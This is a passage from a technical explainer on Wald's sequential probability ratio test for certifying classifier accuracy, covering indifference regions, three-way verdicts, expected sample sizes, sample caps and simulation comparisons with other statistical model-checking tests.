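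### Error rates of the procedure

α and β are error rates of the procedure. The chance that a certified classifier is good also depends on what kinds of classifiers developers submit, so a pass does not by itself mean there is a 99% chance that the classifier is good.

Suppose developers submit 1,000 classifiers with an accuracy of 99.8% and 1,000 with an accuracy of 99.6%. About 990 of the good ones and 10 of the bad ones pass, so 1% of the passes are wrong. If developers submit 9,000 bad ones instead, the same test at the same strength passes about 90 of them, and the share of wrong passes rises to 8%.

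Classifiers inside the indifference region can account for more of the passes below the required accuracy than the bad ones outside it. If we go back to 1,000 of each and add 1,000 classifiers with an accuracy of 99.65%, about 66 of the added ones pass. This means 76 of the 1,066 certified classifiers (7%) have an accuracy below the required 99.7%. β limits only the ten that come from the 99.6% group. Lowering β would reduce the number of passes at both 99.6% and 99.65%, but the guarantee would still cover only the classifiers at 99.6%. A tester who expects many borderline submissions should change the position or width of the region.

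### Putting the region on the safe side

Wald's test does not require θ to be in the middle of the indifference region. If 99.7% is a real safety limit, the tester can set p1 = 99.7% and p0 = 99.9%, so that the whole region lies above the limit. Any classifier with an accuracy of 99.7% or less then passes at most 1% of the time, so a pass supports what people are likely to take it to mean, which is that the classifier's accuracy is above 99.7%.

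The calculations are the same as in a test for "at least 99.8%" with δ = 0.1 points, which was one of the requirements that Phan and colleagues tested in 2017. Only the stated level differs, so anyone who needs 99.7% can read a pass in that test as a certificate with a one-sided region.

The one-sided test makes it harder for the developer's classifier to pass. A classifier with an accuracy of 99.8% passes the symmetric test for 99.7% about 99% of the time, but passes the one-sided test only about 31% of the time. To be almost sure of passing the one-sided test, it needs an accuracy of 99.9%. The tester can lower this requirement by setting p0 = 99.8%, but this halves the width of the indifference region, so the test needs more samples.

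The region can also lie wholly below the required level, with p0 = 99.7% and p1 = 99.5%. This protects the developer, because every classifier that meets the requirement has at least a 99% chance of passing. It might suit a contract under which a fail triggers a penalty. It is wrong for a safety certificate, because a classifier slightly below the required level is also likely to pass.

It is often easier to choose the two edges directly, without naming a central level. The medical study *Sentinel lymph node biopsy for breast cancer using methylene blue dye* does this to track how quickly surgeons learn to find a particular lymph node. It sets 15% as an acceptable failure rate and 30% as an unacceptable one. The midpoint, 22.5%, has no such meaning. With α = 5% and β = 20%, nine successes in a row are enough to accept the surgeon's performance, and four failures in a row are enough to reject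 it.

For a classifier, p1 would be an accuracy so low that using the classifier would be a mistake, and p0 an accuracy so high that rejecting it would be a waste. The indifference region between them has to be narrow if a small increase in accuracy would take the tester from regretting acceptance to regretting rejection.

### When δ is large compared with the error rate

Phan and colleagues used δ = 0.1 points for every requirement. That is small on the scale of accuracy, but for rare errors its size relative to the permitted error rate is what matters. The table shows how the test changes as the permitted rate falls while δ stays at 0.1 points and both bounds stay at 1%. The table applies to false negatives and to any other kind of error.

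| Permitted error rate | The two hypotheses | Factor by which one error multiplies Λ | Error-free samples needed to pass | Fewest errors that can cause a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% and 0.6% | 1.5 | 2,287 | 12 |
| 0.3% | 0.2% and 0.4% | 2 | 2,291 | 7 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% and 0.3% | 3 | 2,293 | 5 |
| 0.11% | 0.01% and 0.21% | 21 | 2,296 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 0% and 0.2% | infinite | 2,296 | 1 |

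The number of error-free samples needed to pass hardly changes, because it depends mainly on the distance between the hypotheses, but the effect of a single error changes enormously. In the last row, δ equals the permitted rate, so the null hypothesis is that the classifier never makes this error. One error disproves that hypothesis, so the sequential test simply fails the classifier at the first error and passes it after 2,296 samples without one. A program that calculates the ratio directly will try to divide by zero when an error occurs.

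This rule still protects users, since a classifier with an error rate of 0.2% passes only about 1% of the time. But α now limits the chance of wrongly failing only for perfect classifiers, which cannot fail anyway. A classifier with an error rate of 0.1%, the permitted level, has about a 10% chance of passing. At 0.05%, half the permitted rate, the chance is about 32%. Even at 0.01%, a tenth of the permitted rate, a classifier fails about one time in five. If δ is larger than the permitted rate, the lower hypothesis is a negative error rate and the test is meaningless.

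It is better to choose δ as a fraction of the permitted error rate. If δ is half that rate, the hypotheses differ by a factor of three, so one error triples the likelihood ratio whether the permitted rate is 0.2% or 0.002%. For a permitted rate of 0.1%, the hypotheses are 0.05% and 0.15%. Certifying a lower permitted rate then takes more samples, but α still limits the chance of failing a classifier that is good but not perfect.

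### Allowing "undecided" as an answer

A narrow or one-sided region still leaves a range of accuracies in which one kind of wrong verdict is common. Younes (2006), in *Error control for probabilistic model checking*, removes this problem by adding a third answer, "undecided". His method bounds the probability of a wrong verdict at every true accuracy, including those near the threshold.

The procedure runs two tests with adjacent indifference regions. For a required accuracy of 99.7% and δ = 0.1 points, the upper test compares 99.8% with 99.7%, and the lower test compares 99.7% with 99.6%. Both can use the same samples. The classifier passes if it passes both tests and fails if it fails both. If the tests disagree, the result is "undecided".

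A classifier below 99.7% can pass overall only by passing the upper test, which happens with probability at most β. A classifier at or above 99.7% can fail overall only by failing the lower test, which happens with probability at most α. Together, the two tests therefore give the guarantee that the continuity argument ruled out for a test with only pass and fail verdicts. This is possible because the probability of a pass no longer has to jump to 1 − α at θ. At exactly 99.7%, with all bounds at 1%, passing and failing each have probability at most 1%, so the answer is "undecided" at least 98% of the time.

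A classifier with 99.65% accuracy passes the ordinary test about 7% of the time, but passes the pair of tests only about 0.02% of the time. At 99.75% accuracy, it passes the pair about 40% of the time, and the result is undecided in nearly all other cases. Outside the indifference region, above 99.8% or below 99.6%, each test is correct at least 99% of the time, so both are correct at least 98% of the time and the result is rarely undecided.

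But each of the two regions is half as wide as the original, so the method needs more samples. Someone also has to decide in advance what to do with an undecided classifier. Deploying it anyway removes the protection against wrong passes. For a safety monitor, the natural policy is to treat "undecided" as a fail for deployment, while telling the developer that the evidence did not show the monitor to be below the required level.

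## How many samples the test needs, compared with a fixed-sample test

The number of samples Wald's test uses varies from run to run, so we compare its expected sample size with the fixed-sample test's sample size. The expected sample size is the average over many runs on the same classifier.

### Wald's identity

Each sample moves ln Λ by a random amount Z, which in the worked example is −0.002006 for a correct answer and +0.693 for an error. If N is the number of samples when the test stops, Wald's identity is

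E[final value of ln Λ] = E[N] · E[Z],

where E means the average.

The identity would be obvious if N were fixed in advance, but here the results determine when the test stops. The proof in *The sequential probability ratio test* expresses the final value as a sum over all possible samples, counting the j-th movement only if the test reaches sample j. Whether it does depends on the first j − 1 results, so it is independent of the j-th. On average, sample j therefore contributes E[Z] times the probability that the test reaches it, and these probabilities add up to E[N]. The identity would fail if the tester could look one result ahead, because they could always stop just before the first error and record only correct answers, however bad the classifier.

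At an accuracy of p0 = 99.8%, the average movement is 0.998 · (−0.002006) + 0.002 · 0.693, or about −0.000616. Without the minus sign, this is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two accuracies p and r is

D(p ‖ r) = p · ln(p/r) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)).

D(p ‖ r) measures how much evidence for p over r an average sample provides when p is the true accuracy. Here D(p0 ‖ p1) is 0.000616 and D(p1 ‖ p0) is 0.000775.

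With α = β = 1% and no overshoot, 99% of runs at p0 end at −4.595 and 1% end at +4.595, so the average final value is −4.503. Dividing by −0.000616 gives an expected sample size of about 7,300. At p1 = 99.6%, the same calculation gives about 5,800. For any α and β, the formulas, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives in an equivalent form, are:

- at p0: E[N] ≈ [ (1 − α) · ln((1 − α)/β) − α · ln((1 − β)/α) ] / D(p0 ‖ p1)
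- at p1: E[N] ≈ [ (1 − β) · ln((1 − β)/α) − β · ln((1 − α)/β) ] / D(p1 ‖ p0)

Overshoot raises the real averages slightly, to roughly 7,340 and 6,130. The increase is larger at p1 because most runs there end in a fail, where the overshoot is larger.

### The fixed-sample test

A fixed-sample test with the same two hypotheses must be long enough for the error counts of a 99.8% classifier and a 99.6% classifier to overlap very little. Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, give the usual normal approximation for its size:

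n ≈ [ ( z_α · √(p0(1 − p0)) + z_β · √(p1(1 − p1)) ) / (p0 − p1) ]².

Here z_α is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, which is 2.326 when α is 1%. The formula gives about 15,700 samples, and the binomial distribution gives about 15,800, with up to 45 errors allowed.

Wald's test therefore uses 53% fewer samples on average than the fixed-sample test at p0 and 63% fewer at p1. Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives a typical reduction of 50% or more.

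The saving depends on the fixed-sample test chosen for comparison. Reijsbergen and colleagues describe a simpler one that always puts the pass mark at the required level θ. In this example, it would need about 21,600 samples, because a pass mark halfway between 99.6% and 99.8% doesn't account for the greater variation in the 99.6% classifier's error count. Comparing Wald's test with this one would exaggerate the benefit of stopping early.

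### No other test does better at p0 or p1

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that an SPRT has an expected sample size no larger, at both p0 and p1, than that of any other test whose two error probabilities are no larger than the SPRT's and whose expected sample sizes exist. The MIT lecture notes call this result "unexpectedly strong", since one might expect another test to save samples at p0 by using more at p1.

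A lower bound, also due to Wald, explains most of the result. If a test's error probabilities are both 1%, Λ averages β/(1 − α), or 1/99, over its passes at p0. The average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so ln Λ averages at most −4.595 over the passes. By the same argument, it averages at most +4.595 over the fails. The overall average at p0 is therefore at most −4.503. Each sample lowers ln Λ by only 0.000616 on average, so the test needs at least 7,314 samples on average. At p1, the minimum average is 5,814. Smaller error probabilities raise both minimums.

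A test reaches this bound only if ln Λ always ends at the same value for a given verdict. In an SPRT, that value varies only because of overshoot. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* equates the SPRT's distance from the bound with the spread of the overshoot. If the overshoot at each boundary is constant, the theorem follows from the bound alone.

The general case needs another argument. According to *Testing randomness* (2019), Wald's original case for the test's efficiency ignored overshoot, and the full proof came only with Wolfowitz. Most of the later proofs that Pabbaraju, Valiant and Verma (2025), in *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality*, summarise use the same idea, which is to put a price on samples and mistakes:

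1. Suppose the classifier's accuracy is p0 with probability π and p1 otherwise. Each sample has a fixed cost, and each kind of wrong verdict has its own cost. The aim is to find the rule with the lowest expected total cost, known as the Bayes risk.
2. At any point, the money already spent is gone. The results matter for the next decision only through Λ, which determines how probable it now is that the classifier is the good one.
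3. If this probability is close to 0 or 1, another sample costs more than it is worth. In between, sampling is worthwhile. The best rule therefore has one lower and one upper boundary for Λ, so it is an SPRT.
4. For any SPRT and any π, there are costs that make that SPRT the best rule. A rival with no larger error probabilities therefore cannot have a smaller expected sample size when we average over p0 and p1 with weights π and 1 − π, because its total cost would then be lower.
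5. This is true for every π. Letting π approach 1 gives the theorem at p0, and letting it approach 0 gives the theorem at p1.

Pabbaraju and colleagues prove a special case using fewer mathematical tools. They consider a coin whose chance of heads is either slightly above one half or below it by the same amount, and draw each possible rule as a coloured grid of head and tail counts. They then change any given rule into two parallel lines, a few squares at a time, while increasing the cost by at most an arbitrarily small amount.

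Fischer and Ramdas point out that the theorem is limited in practice because it compares an SPRT with tests that match its actual error probabilities, not the ones the tester requested. In the worked example, the usual boundaries give a 99.8% classifier about a 0.8% chance of failing, although the tester allowed 1%. Lowering the upper boundary from 99 to about 79 raises this chance to 1% and reduces the average number of samples at p1 from about 6,130 to about 5,830, close to the minimum of 5,814.

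### Between the two accuracies

The theorem applies only at p0 and p1. Inside the indifference region, the test takes longer because evidence for one hypothesis keeps cancelling evidence for the other. It takes longest near an error rate of 0.289%, where the average change in ln Λ per sample is zero. Wald's identity can't give the expected sample size there, because both sides are zero.

When ln Λ has no drift, the expected number of samples follows from a similar identity for (ln Λ)². Each sample increases the average of (ln Λ)² by the variance of a single movement, which here is 0.002006 · 0.693 = 0.00139. The test ends, with either verdict, when (ln Λ)² reaches about 4.595², or 21.1. It therefore needs about 21.1 / 0.00139 ≈ 15,200 samples on average, only 3% fewer than the fixed-sample test. With the usual boundaries, overshoot adds about 5%, which eliminates the saving.

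Stricter error bounds make this worst case worse. With α = β = 0.1%, the boundaries for ln Λ are at ±6.907, and the average at zero drift rises to about 34,300 samples. The fixed-sample test needs about 27,700, so Wald's test needs 24% more on average. This happens because the sequential test's worst-case average grows with the square of the distance to the boundaries, while the fixed-sample size grows with the square of z_α, which increases more slowly. In this example, the two sample sizes are equal when both bounds are about 0.75%.

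The table gives the average number of samples at other accuracies, calculated from Wald's identity and his approximation for the chance that the classifier passes. The calculation ignores overshoot in every row except the first, which is exact.

| True accuracy | Average samples, α = β = 1% | Average samples, α = β = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,291 | 3,444 |
| 99.9% | 3,500 | 5,300 |
| 99.8% (p0) | 7,300 | 11,200 |
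| 99.75% | 12,500 | 22,800 |
| 99.71% (no drift) | 15,200 | 34,300 |
| 99.7% (θ) | 14,700 | 32,300 |
| 99.65% | 9,300 | 15,600 |
| 99.6% (p1) | 5,800 | 8,900 |
| 99% | 930 | 1,400 |
| Fixed-sample test, any accuracy | 15,700 | 27,700 |

With the stricter bounds, Wald's test needs more samples than the fixed-sample test only when the classifier's accuracy is between about 99.69% and 99.74%. But this range includes the required accuracy, 99.7%, and a developer who trains a classifier until it just meets the requirement is likely to submit one whose accuracy falls there.

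Exact calculations for other hypotheses show the same pattern. Novikov and colleagues compared the SPRT with the fixed-sample test for four pairs of rates, from 5% against 15% to 40% against 50%. For each pair, they assumed a true rate between the two, where sequential tests need the most samples. They adjusted each SPRT's boundaries to give the intended error probabilities. With both error probabilities at 1%, the SPRT used 3% to 5% fewer samples on average than the fixed-sample test. With both at 0.1%, it used 20% to 24% more.

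They also argue that the average sample size at this rate matters little in practice, because the verdict there is close to a coin flip whichever test one uses. That is a good reason not to choose a test by its worst case alone. But a tester doesn't know the true accuracy beforehand and has to pay for the labels regardless, so the worst case still matters for the budget.

### How the cost grows with precision

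For a small half-width δ, both Kullback–Leibler divergences are close to 2δ²/(θ(1 − θ)). Halving δ therefore makes the evidence from each sample about four times weaker, and the test about four times longer. The fixed-sample size also grows with 1/δ², so the proportion saved stays roughly the same. For a required accuracy of 99.7% and both bounds at 1%:

| Half-width δ | SPRT at p0 | SPRT at p1 | SPRT with no drift | SPRT with no errors | Fixed-sample test |
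|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 7,300 | 5,800 | 15,200 | 2,291 | 15,700 |
| 0.05 points | 28,300 | 25,300 | 62,600 | 4,582 | 64,300 |

An error-free classifier needs only twice as many samples at the smaller δ as at the larger. The increase is nearly the same for any classifier far above the indifference region. For example, one with 99.9% accuracy needs about 3,500 samples on average at the larger δ and 6,900 at the smaller. If the developer expects the classifier to exceed the requirement comfortably, a test with a narrow indifference region should therefore need far fewer samples if it is sequential than if its sample size is fixed.

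If the tester sets δ to half the permitted error rate ε and both bounds to 1%, the SPRT averages about 10/ε samples at p0 and 7/ε at p1, while the fixed-sample test needs about 20/ε. For a permitted error rate of 0.2%, these are about 5,000, 3,500 and 10,000 samples. For 0.002%, each figure is a hundred times larger. Stopping early saves about half the labels or more, but the number needed still grows in proportion to 1/ε.

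### Why a run has no upper limit

The two boundary lines are parallel, so they never meet. In the worked example, the test would never reach a decision on a classifier that made one error in every 346 or 347 answers, evenly spaced, because each error would offset the correct answers before it.

Very long runs are rare because random errors are not evenly spaced, but they are not negligible. At the zero-drift accuracy, more than a third of runs outlast the fixed-sample test's 15,700 samples. After that, the chance that a run is still going halves with roughly every 9,000 further samples, and about one run in a hundred takes more than 60,000. Even at 99.8% accuracy, where the average run takes 7,300 samples, about one in twenty lasts longer than the fixed-sample test. Novikov and colleagues found similarly long runs in their exact calculations. When the error bounds were 2.5% or lower, the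 length that only 1% of runs exceed was three to five times the fixed-sample size, which they call "catastrophic" for the SPRT.

### Capping the number of samples

Most testers need a limit. Its effect on the error bounds depends on what happens to a classifier that reaches it without a verdict.

If the test times out, the tester can report the result as inconclusive, as Reijsbergen and colleagues do. Both error bounds remain valid, because the classifier still passes or fails only when Λ crosses a boundary. The tester can instead treat a time-out as a fail, which preserves the bound on wrong passes but makes a good classifier more likely to fail. With a cap of 15,700 samples, a 99.8% classifier would time out about 5% of the time.

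Forcing a verdict at the cap weakens the bounds on both wrong fails and wrong passes. *Sequential Analysis Techniques for Correlation Studies in Particle Astronomy* (2007) follows Wald's method, which rejects the null hypothesis if Λ is above 1 at the cap and accepts it otherwise. This adds a wrong fail when a good classifier has Λ above 1 at the cap but would have passed if the test had continued, and a wrong pass when a bad classifier has Λ of 1 or less but would have failed.

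A verdict forced at the cap can be wrong only if a fixed-sample test with the same samples and pass mark would also be wrong. Each error probability of the capped test is therefore at most the sum of the corresponding error probabilities of the uncapped SPRT and the fixed-sample test. With a cap of 15,800 samples and a pass mark of 45 errors, that sum is about 2%.

To keep the total at 1%, the tester can give each part a bound of 0.5%. The boundaries for Λ become 200 and 1/200, and the cap is about 19,300 samples, the size of a fixed-sample test with 0.5% bounds. This test uses about 8,500 samples on average at p0 and 6,800 at p1. Its maximum is 23% higher than the sample size of an ordinary fixed-sample test at 1%, but its averages are about half that size. It is usually a better choice than the uncapped test for a tester with a limited budget.

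Some sequential tests limit the number of samples they can take. In the 1950s, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest average sample count at the accuracy where that average is largest. Lorden later proposed an approximate solution, the 2-SPRT, which uses a third accuracy p\* between p0 and p1. The classifier fails when its results are at least 1/α times as probable at p\* as at p0, and passes when they are at least 1/β times as probable at p\* as at p1. These two boundaries converge, so the test must stop by a fixed number of samples. In the worked example, with p\* at 99.71%, the 2-SPRT always stops within about 26,700 samples and averages roughly 10,000 at p0 and 8,000 at p1.

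Stepanov and Novikov (2026), in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, simulated the SPRT and the 2-SPRT 20,000 times at each of three true values, with normally distributed data and matched error rates of just under 4%. When the true value was midway between the hypotheses, the 2-SPRT reduced the average length from 42.4 observations to 37.1 and the longest run from 384 to 77. When the true value matched either hypothesis, the 2-SPRT's average was higher, about 27.0 observations against 24.3. The Wald–Wolfowitz theorem implies that some increase in these cases is unavoidable.

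### When a fixed-sample test is better

Stopping early saves money only if the tester doesn't have to pay for the remaining labels. That is possible with a simulator that labels states on demand, but not with a contractor who labels 15,800 images as a single order. If labels arrive in smaller batches, the tester can check the boundaries after each batch. The error bounds still hold, since the proof only requires Λ to be at or beyond a boundary when the test stops, and the test normally uses less than one batch of extra labels. Stepanov and Novikov instead make the first crossing final, so later results in the same batch cannot reverse the verdict. Either rule works if the tester chooses it beforehand.

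A limit on the number of samples can also favour a fixed-sample test. *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem* (Fauss, Poor and Zoubir, 2026) considers tests that have such a limit and do not decide at random when to stop. If the only aim is to minimise the error probabilities, the best of these tests uses every sample allowed, because extra information never makes the best possible verdict less reliable. Under such a limit, sequential testing is worthwhile only if stopping early has some value of its own.

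In the third case, the tester needs an estimate of the accuracy as well as a verdict. Wald's test distorts the observed error rate because it stops when the results look extreme. In the worked example, the observed error rate is always below 0.289% after a pass and above it after a fail, so a true rate of exactly 0.289% would be underestimated after every pass and overestimated after every fail. *Corrected confidence intervals for secondary parameters following sequential tests* reports simulations in which ordinary confidence intervals contained the true value less often than they should after a capped SPRT. Statisticians have developed corrections, but a fixed sample avoids the problem. With 15,700 samples, a tester can decide whether a 99.8% classifier passes and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.09 percentage points, at 99% confidence.

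## Simulations in which the true rate is known

The sample sizes in the previous section come from formulas, many of which ignore overshoot. Simulation provides an independent check: a program flips a virtual coin whose bias the experimenter has set, applies the test to the flips, and counts how often the verdict is right. Reijsbergen and colleagues did this for seven tests, five of which came from software or papers on statistical model checking. They ran each test 1,000 times per setting with both error bounds at 5%, and recorded the share of correct verdicts, the share of runs without a verdict, and the average number of samples. If a sequential test was still running after 60 seconds, they counted that run as having no verdict.

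### What suffers when the true rate is near the level

Each of the three classes that Reijsbergen and colleagues distinguish has its own weakness near the required level θ and its own parameter:

- Correctness (class I). The test may give the wrong verdict too often if the true rate is inside the indifference region, whose half-width is δ.
- The chance of any verdict (class II). Wrong verdicts stay rare, but the test may often end without a verdict if the true rate is within a distance ζ of the level.
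- Running time (class III). The test eventually reaches a reliable verdict at any true rate other than θ itself, but may need an enormous number of samples. The tester supplies a guess γ of the distance between the true rate and the level, which affects only the running time.

The seven tests work as follows:

| Test | What suffers | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| SPRT | Correctness | Wald's test, with hypotheses at θ − δ and θ + δ |
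| Gauss-SSP | Correctness | Draws a fixed number of samples and checks whether the share of successes is above or below θ |
| Gauss-CI | Chance of a verdict | Draws a fixed number of samples and gives a verdict only if θ lies outside a normal-approximation confidence interval |
| Chernoff-CI | Chance of a verdict | Does the same with a wider interval that doesn't rely on the normal approximation |
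| Chow–Robbins | Chance of a verdict | Samples until a normal-approximation interval is narrow enough, then gives a verdict only if θ lies outside it |
| Azuma | Running time | Stops when the successes differ from the number expected at θ by a margin that grows like N^(3/4), where N is the number of samples |
| Darling–Robbins | Running time | Stops when that difference exceeds a margin that grows like √(N log N) |

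De Boer, Reijsbergen and Scheinhardt (2015) write in *Interactive comparison of hypothesis tests for statistical model checking* that most model checkers don't let the user choose among these tests. They suggest that the SPRT is popular partly because the first paper on statistical model checking used it. Its popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is the best choice.

### A true rate far from the level

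In the easiest setting, the level was 0.5 and the true rate 0.6. The columns show the average number of samples for three values of the parameter that each test uses (δ, ζ or γ):

| Test | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Correct verdicts at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPRT | 37 | 371 | 3,670 | 95.0% |
| Gauss-SSP | 64 | 6,760 | 676,000 | 94.3% |
| Gauss-CI | 258 | 26,300 | 2,630,000 | 95.3% |
| Chernoff-CI | 600 | 59,900 | 5,990,000 | 99.3% |
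| Chow–Robbins | 247 | 25,200 | 2,520,000 | 94.8% |
| Azuma | 380 | 1,840 | 17,200 | 100% |
| Darling–Robbins | 1,170 | 1,490 | 1,990 | 100% |

At the two smaller values, every test was right in all 1,000 runs. The SPRT used 43% fewer samples than its fixed-sample counterpart, Gauss-SSP, at δ = 0.1, and 99.5% fewer at δ = 0.001.

The reason is easy to see at a level of 0.5, where a success and a failure move the likelihood ratio by the same factor in opposite directions. The SPRT therefore depends only on the lead, which is the number of successes minus the number of failures. At δ = 0.1, each success multiplies the ratio in favour of the higher rate by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. It takes eight factors of 1.5 to pass the boundary of 0.95/0.05 = 19, so the test stops when either outcome leads by 8. The required lead grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ, reaching 74 at δ = 0.01 and 737 at δ = 0.001.

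With a true rate of 0.6, the lead grows by one every five samples on average, whatever δ is. A lead of 737 therefore takes about 3,685 samples, close to the simulated 3,670. Gauss-SSP uses a sample size fixed in advance for a true rate at the edge of the indifference region. That size grows with 1/δ², and the test cannot stop early even when the true rate is a hundred half-widths from the level.

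The very large savings in the simulation are a guide to how quickly the SPRT rejects poor classifiers. It can't save as much when certifying good ones, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. If the required accuracy is 99.7% and δ is 0.1 percentage points, even a perfect classifier is only 3δ above the requirement. In the worked example with 1% error bounds, a perfect classifier passes after 2,291 samples, about a seventh of the fixed-sample size of 15,700. A poor classifier can be much further from the required accuracy. One with 90% accuracy usually fails at its seventh error, after about 70 samples.

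### A true rate almost at the level

Reijsbergen and colleagues then moved the true rate to 0.501 and kept the level at 0.5. Because the SPRT stops at a fixed lead L in either direction, the fair-game argument gives its chance of a correct verdict exactly:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^L),

where p is the true rate. The table compares this formula with the simulation:

| δ | Lead needed | SPRT correct, calculated | SPRT correct, simulated | SPRT average samples | Gauss-SSP correct, simulated | Gauss-SSP samples |
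|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 50.8% | 48.2% | 68 | 48.3% | 64 |
| 0.01 | 74 | 57.3% | 54.1% | 5,420 | 59.0% | 6,760 |
| 0.001 | 737 | 95.0% | 93.8% | 312,000 | 96.2% | 676,000 |

With 1,000 runs, the simulated shares near one half have a margin of error of about three percentage points, so they agree with the calculation about as well as one can expect.

When the true rate is 0.501 and δ = 0.1, the SPRT is about equally likely to return either verdict. This doesn't violate its guarantee, because 0.501 is well inside the indifference region from 0.4 to 0.6. The test stops after 68 samples on average and reports its verdict in the same form as it would for a true rate of 0.9, with no warning that the verdict is unreliable. The user's only protection is the choice of δ, which the tester has to make without knowing the true rate.

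Inside the region, the SPRT also loses most of its advantage in sample size. Reijsbergen and colleagues conclude that its average sample size seems to grow in proportion to 1/δ, but their figures support this only when the true rate is far from the level. At a true rate of 0.501, reducing δ from 0.1 to 0.01 made the test about 80 times longer, because the lead has almost no drift and so takes roughly L² samples to reach L.

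As in the test for 99.7% accuracy, the two verdicts aren't always equally likely when the true rate equals the level. With a level of 0.2, a true rate of 0.21 and δ = 0.1, the SPRT was right 65.8% of the time, partly because it is biased towards "above" at this level. The likelihood ratio has no drift at a rate of about 0.186, so by Wald's approximation the test also returns "above" about 59% of the time when the true rate is exactly 0.2.

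In Stepanov and Novikov's simulation, the SPRT also chose each verdict about half the time when the true rate was midway between the hypotheses. When the true rate equaled either hypothesis, the test was wrong less often than the 5% requested. They also calculated how much this unused error allowance increases the sample size for 0/1 data, with hypotheses of 0.3 and 0.5. With Wald's boundaries, the average sample size at the worst true rate is 56.9. Adjusting the boundaries so that both error rates are actually 5% reduces it to 50.8, and the best plan their search found reduces it to 45.0.

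At a true rate of 0.501, Gauss-CI with ζ = 0.1 gave no verdict in 89.8% of runs, the correct one in 5.5% and the wrong one in 4.7%. The error bound held only because verdicts were rare, and those the test did give were right just 54% of the time. To reach the correct verdict in 95% of runs, Gauss-CI needed ζ = 0.001 and 2.63 million samples, about eight times as many as the SPRT with δ = 0.001.

### The price of having no indifference region

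The Azuma and Darling–Robbins tests avoid both problems because their boundaries grow faster than √N but more slowly than N. If the true rate is θ, the difference between the number of successes and the number expected at θ fluctuates by chance, by an amount that grows like √N. It would eventually cross any boundary that grows no faster than that. If the true rate differs from θ, the difference grows in proportion to N, but it could still never reach a boundary that also grows in proportion to N when the true rate is close enough to θ.

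The Azuma test uses the margin a · (N + k)^(3/4), and each of its error probabilities is at most e^(−2a²√k). With a = 0.327 and k = 195, the values for a guess of 0.1, this bound is 5%. *A sequential hypothesis test based on a generalized Azuma inequality* (Reijsbergen, Scheinhardt and de Boer, 2015) derives the bound from a result about the probability that the running total in a fair game ever crosses such a curve.

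At a true rate of 0.501, the Darling–Robbins test was right in all 1,000 runs for every guess and needed between 22 and 27 million samples on average. The Azuma test was also always right when the guess was exactly 0.001, and needed only 3.8 million. With guesses of 0.1 and 0.01, it reached no verdict within 60 seconds, or about 240 million samples. The theory predicts this for the guess of 0.1, where the expected path doesn't reach the boundary until about 11.5 billion samples. For the guess of 0.01, the expected path should reach the boundary after about 115 million samples, so the theory doesn't explain the missing verdicts.

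The Azuma test is so sensitive because its margin grows quickly. If the true rate is a small distance d from the level, the path meets the boundary after about (a/d)⁴ samples, so halving the distance multiplies the number of samples by 16. For the Darling–Robbins test, the factor is only slightly more than 4. Reijsbergen and colleagues calculated how many samples both tests need when the distance is 0.0001. If the tester guesses this distance correctly, the Azuma test needs about 390 million samples and the Darling–Robbins test 2.7 billion. If the tester guesses 0.1, the Azuma test needs 115 trillion and the Darling–Robbins test 3.5 billion. Darling–Robbins is therefore the better choice for a tester who has no idea how close the true rate is to the level.

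These tests are sometimes faster than the SPRT. At a true rate of 0.6, Darling–Robbins needed at most 1,990 samples, while the SPRT with δ = 0.001 needed 3,670. This is consistent with the SPRT's optimality, which holds only when the true rate equals one of its two hypothesized rates.

The Azuma and Darling–Robbins tests are badly suited to accurate classifiers because their margins don't depend on the required accuracy. The variance of a single result is about 84 times smaller near 99.7% accuracy than near 50%, where it is greatest, but the margins don't shrink to match. For a classifier with 99.8% accuracy and a requirement of 99.7%, the Azuma test would need about 3.9 million samples and Darling–Robbins about 22 million, even with a correct guess. The SPRT with the same 5% error bounds and δ = 0.1 percentage points needs about 4,300.

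### Recent audits of model-checking software

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the default methods of current statistical model checkers. It calls a method sound if its confidence interval contains the true value at least as often as stated, whatever that value is. For estimating a probability, five of eight tools use a sound method when the user fixes the number of samples, but only two of ten do when the user fixes the width of the interval. By this standard, the Wilson interval in the 2017 classifier paper is unsound and the Clopper–Pearson interval in the 2018 paper is sound.

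Budde and colleagues regard the SPRT as sound if the user treats the indifference region as the permitted error. They reject the Chow–Robbins method because its guarantee holds only in the limit as the interval's width shrinks to zero. In the 2014 simulations, that method gave 93% to 95% correct verdicts when ζ matched the true distance, but those simulations used rates of 0.21 to 0.6. Suppose a tester applies it to a classifier with 99% accuracy, requires 99.7%, and takes at least 100 samples. There is a 37% chance that the first 100 predictions are all correct. The normal-approximation interval then has zero width at 100%, so the classifier wrongly passes at once.

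The audit also tested Chow–Robbins intervals with a nominal confidence of 95% on 44 benchmark problems. The intervals contained the true value only 72.3% of the time on the worst problem, and their coverage was statistically significantly below 95% on 16 of the 44. These problems concerned average rewards rather than yes-or-no outcomes, so the size of the shortfall doesn't carry over to classifiers.

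Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found a related mistake in software for Markov decision processes, which combine chance with choices of action. Most of the published procedures they reviewed recompute an ordinary confidence interval as data arrive and stop when it is narrow enough, which invalidates the procedures' correctness proofs. With the standard intervals, some true rates are certain to fall outside the interval at some point if sampling continues forever.

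Their remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with the stated probability, are all correct. A tester can keep sampling until θ falls outside the interval, which gives a modern version of the tests without an indifference region. Some of these sequences account for the variance, unlike the Azuma and Darling–Robbins margins. Kueffner and colleagues needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. Part of that gain came from a better way of choosing what to sample, so a tester with a single classifier shouldn't expect as much.

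### What coin flips leave out

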